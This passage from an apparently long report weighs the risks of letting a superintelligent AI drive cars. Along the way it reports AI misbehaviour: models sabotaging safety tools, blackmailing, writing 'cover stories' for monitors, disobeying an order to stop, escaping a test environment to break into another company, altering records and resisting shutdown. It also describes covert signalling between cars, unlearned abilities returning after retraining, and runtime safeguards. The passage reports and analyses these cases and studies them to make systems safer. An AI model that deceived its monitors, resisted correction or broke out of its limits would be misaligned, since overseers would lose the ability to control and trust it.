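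A second experiment looked at how harmful aims might develop. Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had taught it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, and that it hid dangerous intentions 70% of the time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

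If driving software learned to exploit a flawed reward function, its other behaviour might get worse in the same way. A specialised system probably has too little general knowledge for this to happen, because it has no concept of sabotage, so the result applies mainly to general-purpose drivers. The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but its other behaviour mostly didn't get worse.

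A system can also disobey because of aims that many people would share. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude found that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. A car might similarly ignore an operator's order to pull over because it judged that stopping there was dangerous. Even if the car were right, the operator would have lost the power to stop it when it was wrong.

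#### Doubts inside the companies

Outsiders can't examine the most capable models, because the companies haven't released them. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources describe models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, including some that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring it. One researcher expects models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

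The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no failure rates. The models are not yet superintelligent, and some employees think the problems can be fixed. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back. The article isn't about driving, but a carmaker that bought a general-purpose model would rely on the developer's assurance about how the model behaves. That assurance would be poor evidence for a safety case if many of the developer's staff doubted it.

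### The case against expecting hostile aims

Many people think these fears come from misunderstanding what computers are. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that computers have no goals except those people give them. In his view, a superintelligent system would wait for instructions. If it improved itself, it would become better at carrying them out, and any departure from them would be an ordinary bug.

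Kaplan's example is an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. After escaping, the model finished the task, reported its results, and showed no sign of pursuing any other goal.

The example supports Kaplan's claim about motives, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because the model broke into another company to complete a test. A car that ran someone over in order to arrive on time would be dangerous even if it had no wishes of its own. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also treats AI systems as tools without purposes of their own, but concludes that a badly stated task could still be disastrous.

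Russell quotes a related argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that people evolved an instinct for self-preservation and machines will have one only if people build it in. Russell replies that nobody has to build it in, because self-preservation follows as a subgoal from almost any other objective. His reply is strong if, as he assumes, the system pursues one fixed objective as effectively as possible. It is less certain for models trained on human writing and then on examples of helpful behaviour, which may not pursue any single objective so consistently.

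Russell argues that a system's ability is separate from its goals, so greater ability doesn't correct a bad goal. For example, a self-driving car's owner can give it any address, and better driving skill won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. He is responding to the more hopeful view that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what people value and act accordingly. His example also gives some support to sceptics of the danger, because it implies that a system wouldn't acquire a bad goal just by becoming more capable.

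Evidence from recent models also gives sceptics some support. Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If the models were imitating stories, the behaviour was not an inevitable result of having goals, and better training could prevent it. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random over long tasks, which also fits poorly with a patient secret plan.

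Neither point settles whether a superintelligent driver's aims would differ from ours. A model that no longer shows a behaviour in a known test may still show it elsewhere, and in 2026 Anthropic published further cases in which models altered records, hid changes to code and protected other models against users' instructions. A system whose work became more erratic the longer it continued could not outperform the best people at long projects, so it would not be superintelligent.

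The sceptics are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce hostility, but they haven't shown that training reliably produces aims that remain safe when a system is capable enough to override people. Russell shows how conflict could arise, but not how likely it is.

### Would keeping it out of cars make any difference?

One objection to banning superintelligent drivers is that a hostile superintelligence wouldn't need permission to drive. In 2015, two security researchers remotely disabled a Jeep's brakes, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A superintelligent system could presumably find such weaknesses far more quickly, or persuade an employee to install its software. Attacking power grids or helping to make a disease might also serve its aims better than taking over cars. On this view, the danger comes from building the system at all, and a ban on driving would give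 up safer roads for very little protection.

Banning a superintelligent system from driving could still help if the system were hostile, although the objection is right that a ban could not make it safe. Breaking into millions of cars from several manufacturers takes work and may leave traces, whereas an authorised driver's commands all look legitimate. And a system that breaks into cars doesn't make anyone dependent on it, so people can still switch it off without stopping traffic.

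How much the ban helps depends on the system's other options. Let *h* be the chance in a given year that a superintelligent system is hostile and tries to cause a catastrophe. Let *a* be its chance of success without the driving role and *b* its chance with it. The role adds

*h*(*b* − *a*)

to the yearly chance of catastrophe. If the system would succeed anyway, *a* and *b* are both close to 1 and the ban hardly matters. If it could do nothing serious even with a fleet, both are close to 0 and the ban hardly matters either. A ban is most useful against a system between these extremes, which might succeed with the fleet and fail without it. The first systems that people call superintelligent could well be of that kind.

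### How small a risk would outweigh the lives saved?

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a million people a year would die on the roads with human drivers, and specialised cars prevented 82% of those deaths everywhere, the same reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes. A perfect superintelligent driver could then save the other 180,000. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The expected deaths balance when the driving role adds a yearly chance of catastrophe of

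180,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000225

or about 1 in 44,000. If the role added 1 in 10,000, it would cost 800,000 expected lives a year to save 180,000. If it added one in a million, the cost would be only 8,000.

The balance changes with the assumptions:

| Lives saved per year | Deaths in a catastrophe | Added yearly risk at which they balance |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 444,000 |
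| 180,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| 590,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 14,000 |
| 180,000 | 80 million | 1 in 440 |

The third row applies if specialised cars could take over only in places that account for half of the deaths. If we counted the future generations who would never be born, the acceptable risk would be much smaller in every row that involves extinction.

#### Why nobody can measure it

By the formula for failure-free miles, it would take about 133,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 44,000. This assumes the risk stays constant, but it would change with every new model. A hostile system waiting for its chance would also produce many years without a catastrophe.

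Engineers usually estimate the probability of a rare disaster by multiplying the probabilities of smaller failures, such as a pump breaking and its backup breaking. A hostile system could choose to cause both failures at once because people are relying on them to be independent.

Expert judgement is far too coarse to measure the risk added by giving a system control of cars. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, those are yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 21,000. To reach the balance point, the driving role would have to add about 6% to the first risk or 46% to the second. Nobody has a method for telling whether it would add 6%, 46% or nothing.

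#### What different reasoners conclude

Someone who decides by expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and compares the totals. Such a person doesn't need a measured risk, but does need to include the chance of being wrong. Suppose a safety argument puts the added risk at one in a billion, and there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, the added risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then almost exactly

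0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000, which is more than twice the balance point. This person would refuse to let the system drive despite being 95% sure that the danger was negligible. With a 1% chance of a mistake, the overall risk would be 1 in 100,000 and the same person would accept.

A more cautious person might refuse in both cases, because extinction is irreversible and specialised cars can keep improving in the meantime. But almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so a rule of refusing whenever extinction is possible would forbid too much unless it had a limit. In this illustration, following the rule would also mean 180,000 more deaths a year.

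Kaplan would add that advanced AI might prevent catastrophes, for instance by designing vaccines. That is a serious argument for building such systems, but they could design vaccines without also being used to drive cars.

The expected-value reasoner's answer could also change if a hostile superintelligence already existed and could achieve its aims without cars. Letting it drive would then add almost nothing to the danger, and the lives saved would favour allowing it. The same person would have had much stronger reasons to oppose building the system.

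Both reasoners should prefer to get the safety gains without giving the superintelligent system control of the fleet. If a smaller system developed with its help could save 162,000 of the 180,000 lives, direct control would save only another 18,000. Direct control would then be worthwhile only if the added risk were below 1 in 444,000 a year, even before counting the effect on people's ability to switch the system off.

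## Can a very capable system be confined to one task?

A company might want a superintelligent system's driving skill without its ability to break into computers or make plans lasting years. There are four ways it could try to get a system that only drives:

- Train a network on driving alone, so that it never learns anything else.
- Distil a specialist from a generalist, by training a smaller network to copy the large one's driving.
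- Remove the general system's other abilities, or block it from using them.
- Leave the system general, but connect it only to the controls that driving requires.

Training on driving alone never produces a superintelligent system. Distillation requires one during development but keeps it out of the car. If developers instead remove or block the general system's other abilities, or limit what it can control, some version of that system still drives the car.

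### Training on driving alone

Today's specialised self-driving cars come fairly close to this approach. But a narrowly trained system may not drive as well as one that has learned about far more than driving.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) show that a very capable system sometimes can't be confined to one task. They trained networks to determine whether certain positions in a row of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each of four simple tasks used four positions, and a compound task used all 16. None of the 40 networks trained on the compound task alone had learned it after two billion examples, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training included the simple tasks. A network that can already do the simple tasks only has to combine four answers, while one trained only on the compound task has to work out the role of all 16 positions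 at once.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Jobs that depend on language seem to need broader training data. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained new networks only on questions and answers from one field. The networks never learned to write properly and scored close to zero. Driving companies have far more data, which already covers simple skills such as staying in lane.

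An ability that a network never learned is also harder to bring back than one that engineers removed later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a language model trained without text about dangerous biology. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining intended to teach it the missing knowledge. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such retraining would cost less than $100. Leaving data out therefore protects well against an ability returning by accident, but not against someone determined to restore it.

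### Distilling a specialist from a generalist

In distillation, the large system (the teacher) and the small one (the student) look at the same scene. Suppose the teacher gives a 70% probability to braking, 25% to slowing gently and 5% to carrying on, and the student gives 40%, 40% and 20%. A common measure of the difference is

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each action and *q* is the student's. Here *D* is about 0.20, and it would be zero if they agreed exactly. Training adjusts the student's internal values, called weights, to reduce *D* over millions of scenes. Waymo already distils large models into the smaller ones in its cars.

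If all the scenes are about driving, the student has little chance to learn anything else. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden abilities pass to a student anyway. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave nearly identical outputs. The bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean, but with a little retraining it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model could learn it. They also trained a new network to imitate the English-only model. When later trained on Korean, it learned the language about as slowly as the English-only model did. Most of the hidden ability also failed to pass to new networks that imitated a model trained to suppress Korean.

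Training a new network is expensive, however. Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning, in which engineers delete parts of the large network and briefly retrain the rest. For recognising handwritten digits and predicting computer code, pruning produced a better small network from the same amount of data. But skills are not cleanly separated within a network. For computer code, deleting parts at random eventually worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant. A pruned driving system might therefore keep fragments of unrelated abilities, and Michaud and colleagues did not measure how much unrelated ability remained in their language models.

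#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. After this training, the second copy was much more likely to choose the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

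A tiny network shows how this could happen. Suppose a single weight *w* affects both the number a model writes, 2*w*, and how hard it brakes, 3*w*. Training the teacher to brake harder raises *w* from 1 to 1.1, so the number it writes rises from 2 to 2.2. A student with the same wiring that starts at *w* = 1 and learns to write 2.2 must also raise *w* to 1.1, which makes it brake harder. A student with separate weights for numbers and braking can learn the numbers without changing how it brakes. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so the student matches the teacher only partially.

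This explanation predicts that traits will pass most easily between copies of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the prediction with small language models called Pythia. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student, whose number lists came from a model without the preference:

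| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every comparison student | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and a different design, OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but in one case where both the starting weights and the order of data differed, the preference rose by 61 points. Tang and colleagues also found that traits passed more reliably, and with less training, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. Learning from probabilities is a normal way to distil a model.

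Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the text that came with the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training and in 13% when given none, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

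Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, argue that LoRA itself is not the cause. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained. But other ways of limiting how much the weights changed had a similar effect, as did adding more varied data. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even when they retrained all the weights of a small model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the effect also varies between models, from large in Qwen to almost absent in Ministral.

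In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that dangerous habits can pass between models in a similar way to a preference for owls. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. In a simulation where the students could investigate before acting, 34% of their attempts permanently destroyed something. The figure was 6% for the original model and 11% for a student of a teacher that had learned to use reversible actions instead. Having another AI model check the plans did not prevent the transfer.

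#### What a distilled driver might inherit

A driving model distilled from a superintelligent system would probably be a much smaller network with a different design, which should weaken subliminal transfer. But it would be trained on an enormous amount of data, and probably on the teacher's output probabilities, and both can strengthen the transfer.

Ordinary copying may matter more, because driving data reflect the teacher's driving habits. If the teacher passes cyclists with 10 centimetres too little room, the student will learn to do the same, even though each example looks acceptable. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that harmful tendencies passed to students even when the students wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it. They conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher as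 well as the data. Engineers who check the training scenes but know little about the superintelligent system's aims therefore lack some of the evidence they need to judge whether the student is safe.

A hidden plan would be harder to pass on than a habit. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to delete things only when it saw a particular phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of a car that drives well only until a certain date. A small network that only turns images into steering also has less capacity for such a plan than a language model does. However, this teacher's habit was weaker than the other teachers' habits, and a superintelligent teacher might deliberately choose examples that transmit a plan.

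Developers can reduce the danger by starting from an unrelated network, mixing in data from good human drivers and testing the student in situations where a bad habit would show. Askin and colleagues also found that training from a well-behaved teacher could undo what a student had learned from a bad one. But it is hard to find a teacher that people trust and that also drives well enough.

### Removing other abilities

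If distillation loses too much skill, a company might keep the general system and try to make it forget everything except driving. Researchers call this unlearning. Most methods start with a list of things to forget, but nobody could list everything a superintelligent system knows. Sasaki and colleagues instead list what the model should keep. Their method has the model write varied text and trains it towards giving every possible next word in that text the same probability, as if it knew nothing about what comes next. At the same time, the model keeps practising the skill it should retain.

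Researchers tried to restrict a language model with seven billion parameters to medicine. Its average score on medical questions fell from 51% to 48%, while its score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%. Prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful answers worked 0.3% of the time, down from 29%. However, it still scored 48% on a set of easy science questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, partly because many of the questions concerned health or biology. A system restricted to driving would presumably also keep some knowledge of nearby subjects, such as crowds, maps and police procedures.

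The forgetting also didn't last. After Sasaki and colleagues retrained one of their models on just 400 examples of ordinary instructions, harmful prompts worked about 40% of the time. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that a model regained nearly all of its removed knowledge of dangerous biology after 200 training steps, and that none of the methods tested prevented this. Newer methods, such as those in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), slow the recovery.

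The company retrains the car's software with every major update, so this problem can arise even if nobody steals the software. A few hundred new examples about roadworks might partly restore abilities that engineers believed they had removed, and tests of the car's driving wouldn't reveal the change. Engineers would have to check for the old abilities after each update and remove any that had returned.

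A more lasting method is to combine unlearning with distillation. Lee and colleagues suppress the unwanted ability, partly scramble a copy of the network's weights, and then train that copy to imitate the unscrambled network. More scrambling makes the ability harder to recover but takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the new network resisted retraining as well as one that had never seen the unwanted data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train one from scratch. They tested small models, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a superintelligent one.

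### Blocking off-topic answers

Engineers can also leave the abilities in place and check each output. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) describes a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. The method pairs a capable language model with a small "guide" trained only on text about the permitted subject.

The capable model proposes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that it would give this answer, *G*(*y*) the probability that the guide would write the same words without seeing the prompt, and *N* the length of the answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The answer goes to the user only if

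log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*

where engineers choose the strictness *k*. Otherwise the model tries again, up to *T* times, and then declines to answer. For every possible prompt, the probability *M*(*y*|*x*) that the combined system gives the answer *y* is then limited by

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The proof is that an answer can pass the check only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The chance of producing it on any one try therefore can't be higher than that, and *T* tries can increase the chance by at most a factor of *T*. This limit does not depend on the prompt, so no wording can get around it.

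Suppose *k* is 5, *T* is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1 in 512, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁸⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. If it gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1 in 8, the limit is 2⁴⁰, which doesn't restrict the answer because no probability can exceed 1.

Stricter limits also block more good answers. On a set of medical questions, the capable model scored 73.4% without the check. It scored 66.7% when no off-topic answer in the test set could have a probability above 1 in 100,000, and 47.7% when the limit was 1 in 10 billion. The limit applies to each answer separately, so the combined probability of a very large number of off-topic answers could still be substantial.

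The guide also doesn't receive the question as input. Emde and colleagues point out that "Once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file a tax report and a terrible answer to how often to shower, but a guide trained on tax advice would accept it in both cases. The guide may also fail to distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. This makes the method poorly suited to driving. It could stop a superintelligent driver from giving passengers legal advice, but not from accelerating when it should brake, because "brake" and "accelerate" are both on-topic.

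### Limiting what the system can do

The remaining option is to keep all the system's knowledge and restrict its actions. The car might accept only steering, acceleration and braking commands, with a maximum speed built into the motor. Engineers could also keep the system off the internet and erase its memory after each journey, which would make it harder to carry out plans lasting years. DrivingBench limited the models' actions in a simple way, by capping the speed they could order.

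Such limits work only if engineers set them up correctly. Anthropic's models reached real organisations' computers during a test that was meant to be closed but was mistakenly connected to the internet. A car needs some connections, such as those for maps, remote assistance and software updates, and the system could get out through any of them.

Limited controls reduce what a hostile or mistaken system could do beyond the car. They protect people near the car much less, because steering and braking are enough to kill someone. A low speed limit would help protect those people, but it would also make the car less useful on most roads.

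### Plans for advanced AI without a general agent

Several researchers want to make this kind of restriction the normal way to build advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects a growing collection of AI services, each doing a particular job, and argues against picturing superintelligence as a single mind with goals. Sotala (2020) explains that a service delivers limited results using limited resources in limited time. Translating a book would count as a service even if the translator had superhuman skill and knew a great deal about history and engineering.

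*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler's slides from the same year, gives the argument in steps. AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a set of tasks. As people automate those tasks, they can produce new services faster, until services exist for almost everything. The ability to develop a new service whenever one is needed would then serve the same function as general intelligence. Under this plan, a city that wanted driverless buses would use development services to build a bus-driving system. That system would not need the ability to build anything, and no single system would need goals beyond its current job.

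In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are more worried about agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. They suggest making agents safer by limiting them to knowledge of one field, a small range of actions and a short planning horizon. A driving system that knows only about roads, controls only one car and plans ten seconds ahead would meet all three limits.

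A proposed guardrail called Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit set by people. It would consider several explanations of what it observed and report how uncertain it was. To make it less likely to influence events, engineers could ask it to predict what would happen if it did not exist.

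For driving, the estimates would have to be extremely precise. Human drivers have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles. A car that travels at 30 miles per hour and makes one decision a second makes 120 decisions per mile, so to match the human rate, its average crash risk could be no more than about 1 in 30 million per decision. The guardrail would also have to respond within a fraction of a second, though it would have more time for less urgent choices, such as whether to enter a flooded street. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing would make the guardrail more accurate and therefore safer, but their paper is a research plan and does not show a working system.

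In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once, and that people should "close the Gates" to building them while continuing to develop AI tools. A specialised robotaxi has autonomy and skill but little generality. A superintelligent adviser whose plans people check has generality and intelligence but less autonomy. A superintelligent system in direct control of a car has all three, so Aguirre's rule would exclude it. The rule would also exclude building such a system for any other purpose, because a system already capable of acting alone could be given more freedom later.

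### Would narrow systems be enough?

All these plans assume that people can separate useful skills from general intelligence. Rare situations on the road make this difficult, because a driving system may need to know about cows, floods and power cuts. The more of these situations it has to handle, the more general it has to be. Nobody can say in advance which knowledge it will never need, so developers can't be sure what to remove.

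Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model's abilities might come from a large collection of separate mechanisms for particular tasks, in which case engineers should be able to transfer the ones that driving needs. But if intelligence is mostly one unified method of solving problems, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build. The success of Waymo's cars suggests that at least a lot of driving skill can be separated.

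Competition could also push companies towards general agents. A firm that licenses one system to drive its lorries, negotiate its contracts and plan its deliveries avoids paying to develop and maintain three. Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI companies are already concentrating on general agents. In driving, though, the economics currently favour specialised systems. GPT-6 Astra was far too slow and expensive for ordinary driving, while a small network can run in the car. A company that has to justify every ability in a safety case also has a reason to leave some out. These advantages are weaker for work without strict time limits or safety rules, so general systems might become common there even if cars continue to use narrow ones.

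Narrow systems might also combine into something general. A city could connect its driving software to services that set traffic lights, dispatch ambulances and write new programs. Drexler expects useful combinations like this, and the result might do nearly everything a single general agent could. But each connection would be visible, and engineers could limit what passes through it and shut down one service without losing the others.

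Secret cooperation would be harder to prevent. A superintelligent driver with no radio could signal to another car through tiny steering movements. Even at one yes-or-no signal per second, it could send about 450 characters an hour. A small specialised network is much less likely to invent such a code. However, subliminal learning shows that related models can pass traits to each other through data that look meaningless to people. Buying the driving and traffic-light systems from developers who started with unrelated models would make this less likely.

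A narrow system can also be very dangerous within its own field. Maiwald and colleagues studied narrow models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. Such models help scientists develop medicines, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, the largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but stayed about as good with other proteins. Retraining that cost at most about $80 restored the lost performance.

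Developers can't remove a car's ability to hit a pedestrian, because the car needs the same skill to avoid one. A specialised driving system could still cause thousands of crashes if its cars shared a fault or criminals took it over. But it could not design a disease or persuade an engineer to leave it switched on, so its worst case is much less bad than that of a superintelligent driver.

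## Can a simpler safeguard make it safe enough?

Nobody can fully specify, test or prove the behaviour of a superintelligent driver, but a company might not have to. It could put a runtime safeguard between the system and the car's controls. The superintelligent system would propose each action, and a much simpler program would check the proposal and take over if it was dangerous. Engineers would then need to verify only the simple program.

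### Relying on something nobody can verify

Lui Sha described this pattern, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The design combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers understand well, and a switch between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), this keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the capable one.

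In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the behavior of a patient in pain, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

Another of Sha's examples is sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and they give it a time limit. A small program then goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the time runs out, the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program. The method works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting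 it.

Driving has no equally simple check for whether a manoeuvre is the right one. Sha's solution checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the manoeuvre. If it might not, the switch rejects the capable controller's command. Otherwise, the switch accepts it. The Boeing 777 works roughly this way. Its main flight software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its backup uses methods from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The main software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle.

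### One cycle of braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane. If the safeguard takes over, the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. The car therefore needs 15 × 0.2 + 15²/12 = 21.75 metres to stop. The safeguard repeats the same steps ten times a second:

1. The sensors measure the car's speed and the gap to the lorry.
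2. The superintelligent driver proposes a command for the next tenth of a second. Here it proposes to continue at the same speed.
3. The safeguard calculates what the speed and the gap would be after that command.
4. It compares the new gap with the distance the car would then need to stop.
5. If the gap is long enough, the car carries out the command. If it isn't, the safeguard discards the command and brakes.

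| Gap now | Gap after the proposed command | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 m | 23.5 m | 21.75 m | Command allowed |
| 23.5 m | 22.0 m | 21.75 m | Command allowed |
| 22.0 m | 20.5 m | 21.75 m | Safeguard brakes |

With 22 metres left, the safeguard has to brake, even though the driver may be just about to. If it brakes now, the car stops 25 centimetres from the lorry. If it waits one more cycle, the car hits the lorry at about 14 km/h, and if it waits a full second, at about 48 km/h. The safeguard has to take over while a safe stop is still possible, because it is too late once a crash looks certain.

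This works because the car starts in a position from which it can stop, and the safeguard only passes commands that leave it in another such position. When a command fails the check, the safeguard stops the car from where it is. The car therefore never gets into a position from which it can't stop, whether the driver is brilliant, mistaken or hostile.

That conclusion assumes, as Sha requires, that the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component works correctly and always runs on time. It also assumes that the safeguard has accurate information about the road. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car at only 1.5 metres per second squared, the car would need 78 metres to stop, so a safeguard that assumed a dry road would brake 56 metres too late.

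### What carmakers have built

Waymo's robotaxis have a safeguard of this general kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company trains large "teacher" models to drive, simulate traffic and criticise driving, then distils each into a smaller "student" that is practical for everyday use. The driving model has a fast part, which combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and a slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, the fast part may find room to pass, while the slower one can signal that the car should turn round. Another component uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a trajectory, which a separate layer then checks.

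These cars therefore already use general-purpose knowledge, but only as advice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes vision-language models as good at interpreting things like a police officer's hand signals, but too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space.

In the same post, Waymo says it rejected a single "end-to-end" network, which turns raw sensor data directly into steering and braking, partly because it is hard to understand how such a network makes its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, adds that even the best models still make things up, and that a car can't start over after a mistake. He says Waymo tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

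Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing behind it, and that better AI could still provide a faster route. Waymo's experience deserves weight, but the company gives no figures for the end-to-end systems it tried, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

Waymo's safeguard is more complex than Sha's. It checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is itself based on AI. That probably lets it detect more kinds of danger but makes it harder to verify. The component that proposes trajectories also supplies signals for checking them, so if it failed to detect a pedestrian, the check might miss that pedestrian too.

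#### NVIDIA and Mercedes

The chip company NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with conventional software. Its driving model, Alpamayo, builds on a vision-language model and gives a short reason for each manoeuvre. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first version, the model plans about six seconds ahead and responds in 99 milliseconds. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that planned without giving reasons. The paper also acknowledges that end-to-end systems remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations.

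NVIDIA named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo. The car probably doesn't run the full research model, because The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) describes Alpamayo as a teacher for smaller models that run on board. NVIDIA pairs the CLA's end-to-end software with a "parallel classical safety stack". According to TechInformed, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that an evaluator returns control to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when the main system's confidence is low.

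Switching to the simpler controller when the system's confidence is low differs from Sha's method, which switches based on whether the car can still recover. A system can be confident and wrong, as KataGo was just before it lost its rings of stones. Low confidence is a useful early warning, but a safeguard also has to check the car's position and speed.

The CLA is also a Level 2 car, so a person still has to watch the road. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani cites the car's top score in Europe's 2025 crash-safety ratings, but those ratings cover crash protection and features such as emergency braking, not driving across a city unaided. In October 2026, Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended their partnership to include future Level 4 limousines. They gave no dates, Zurvas (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*.

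#### Tesla

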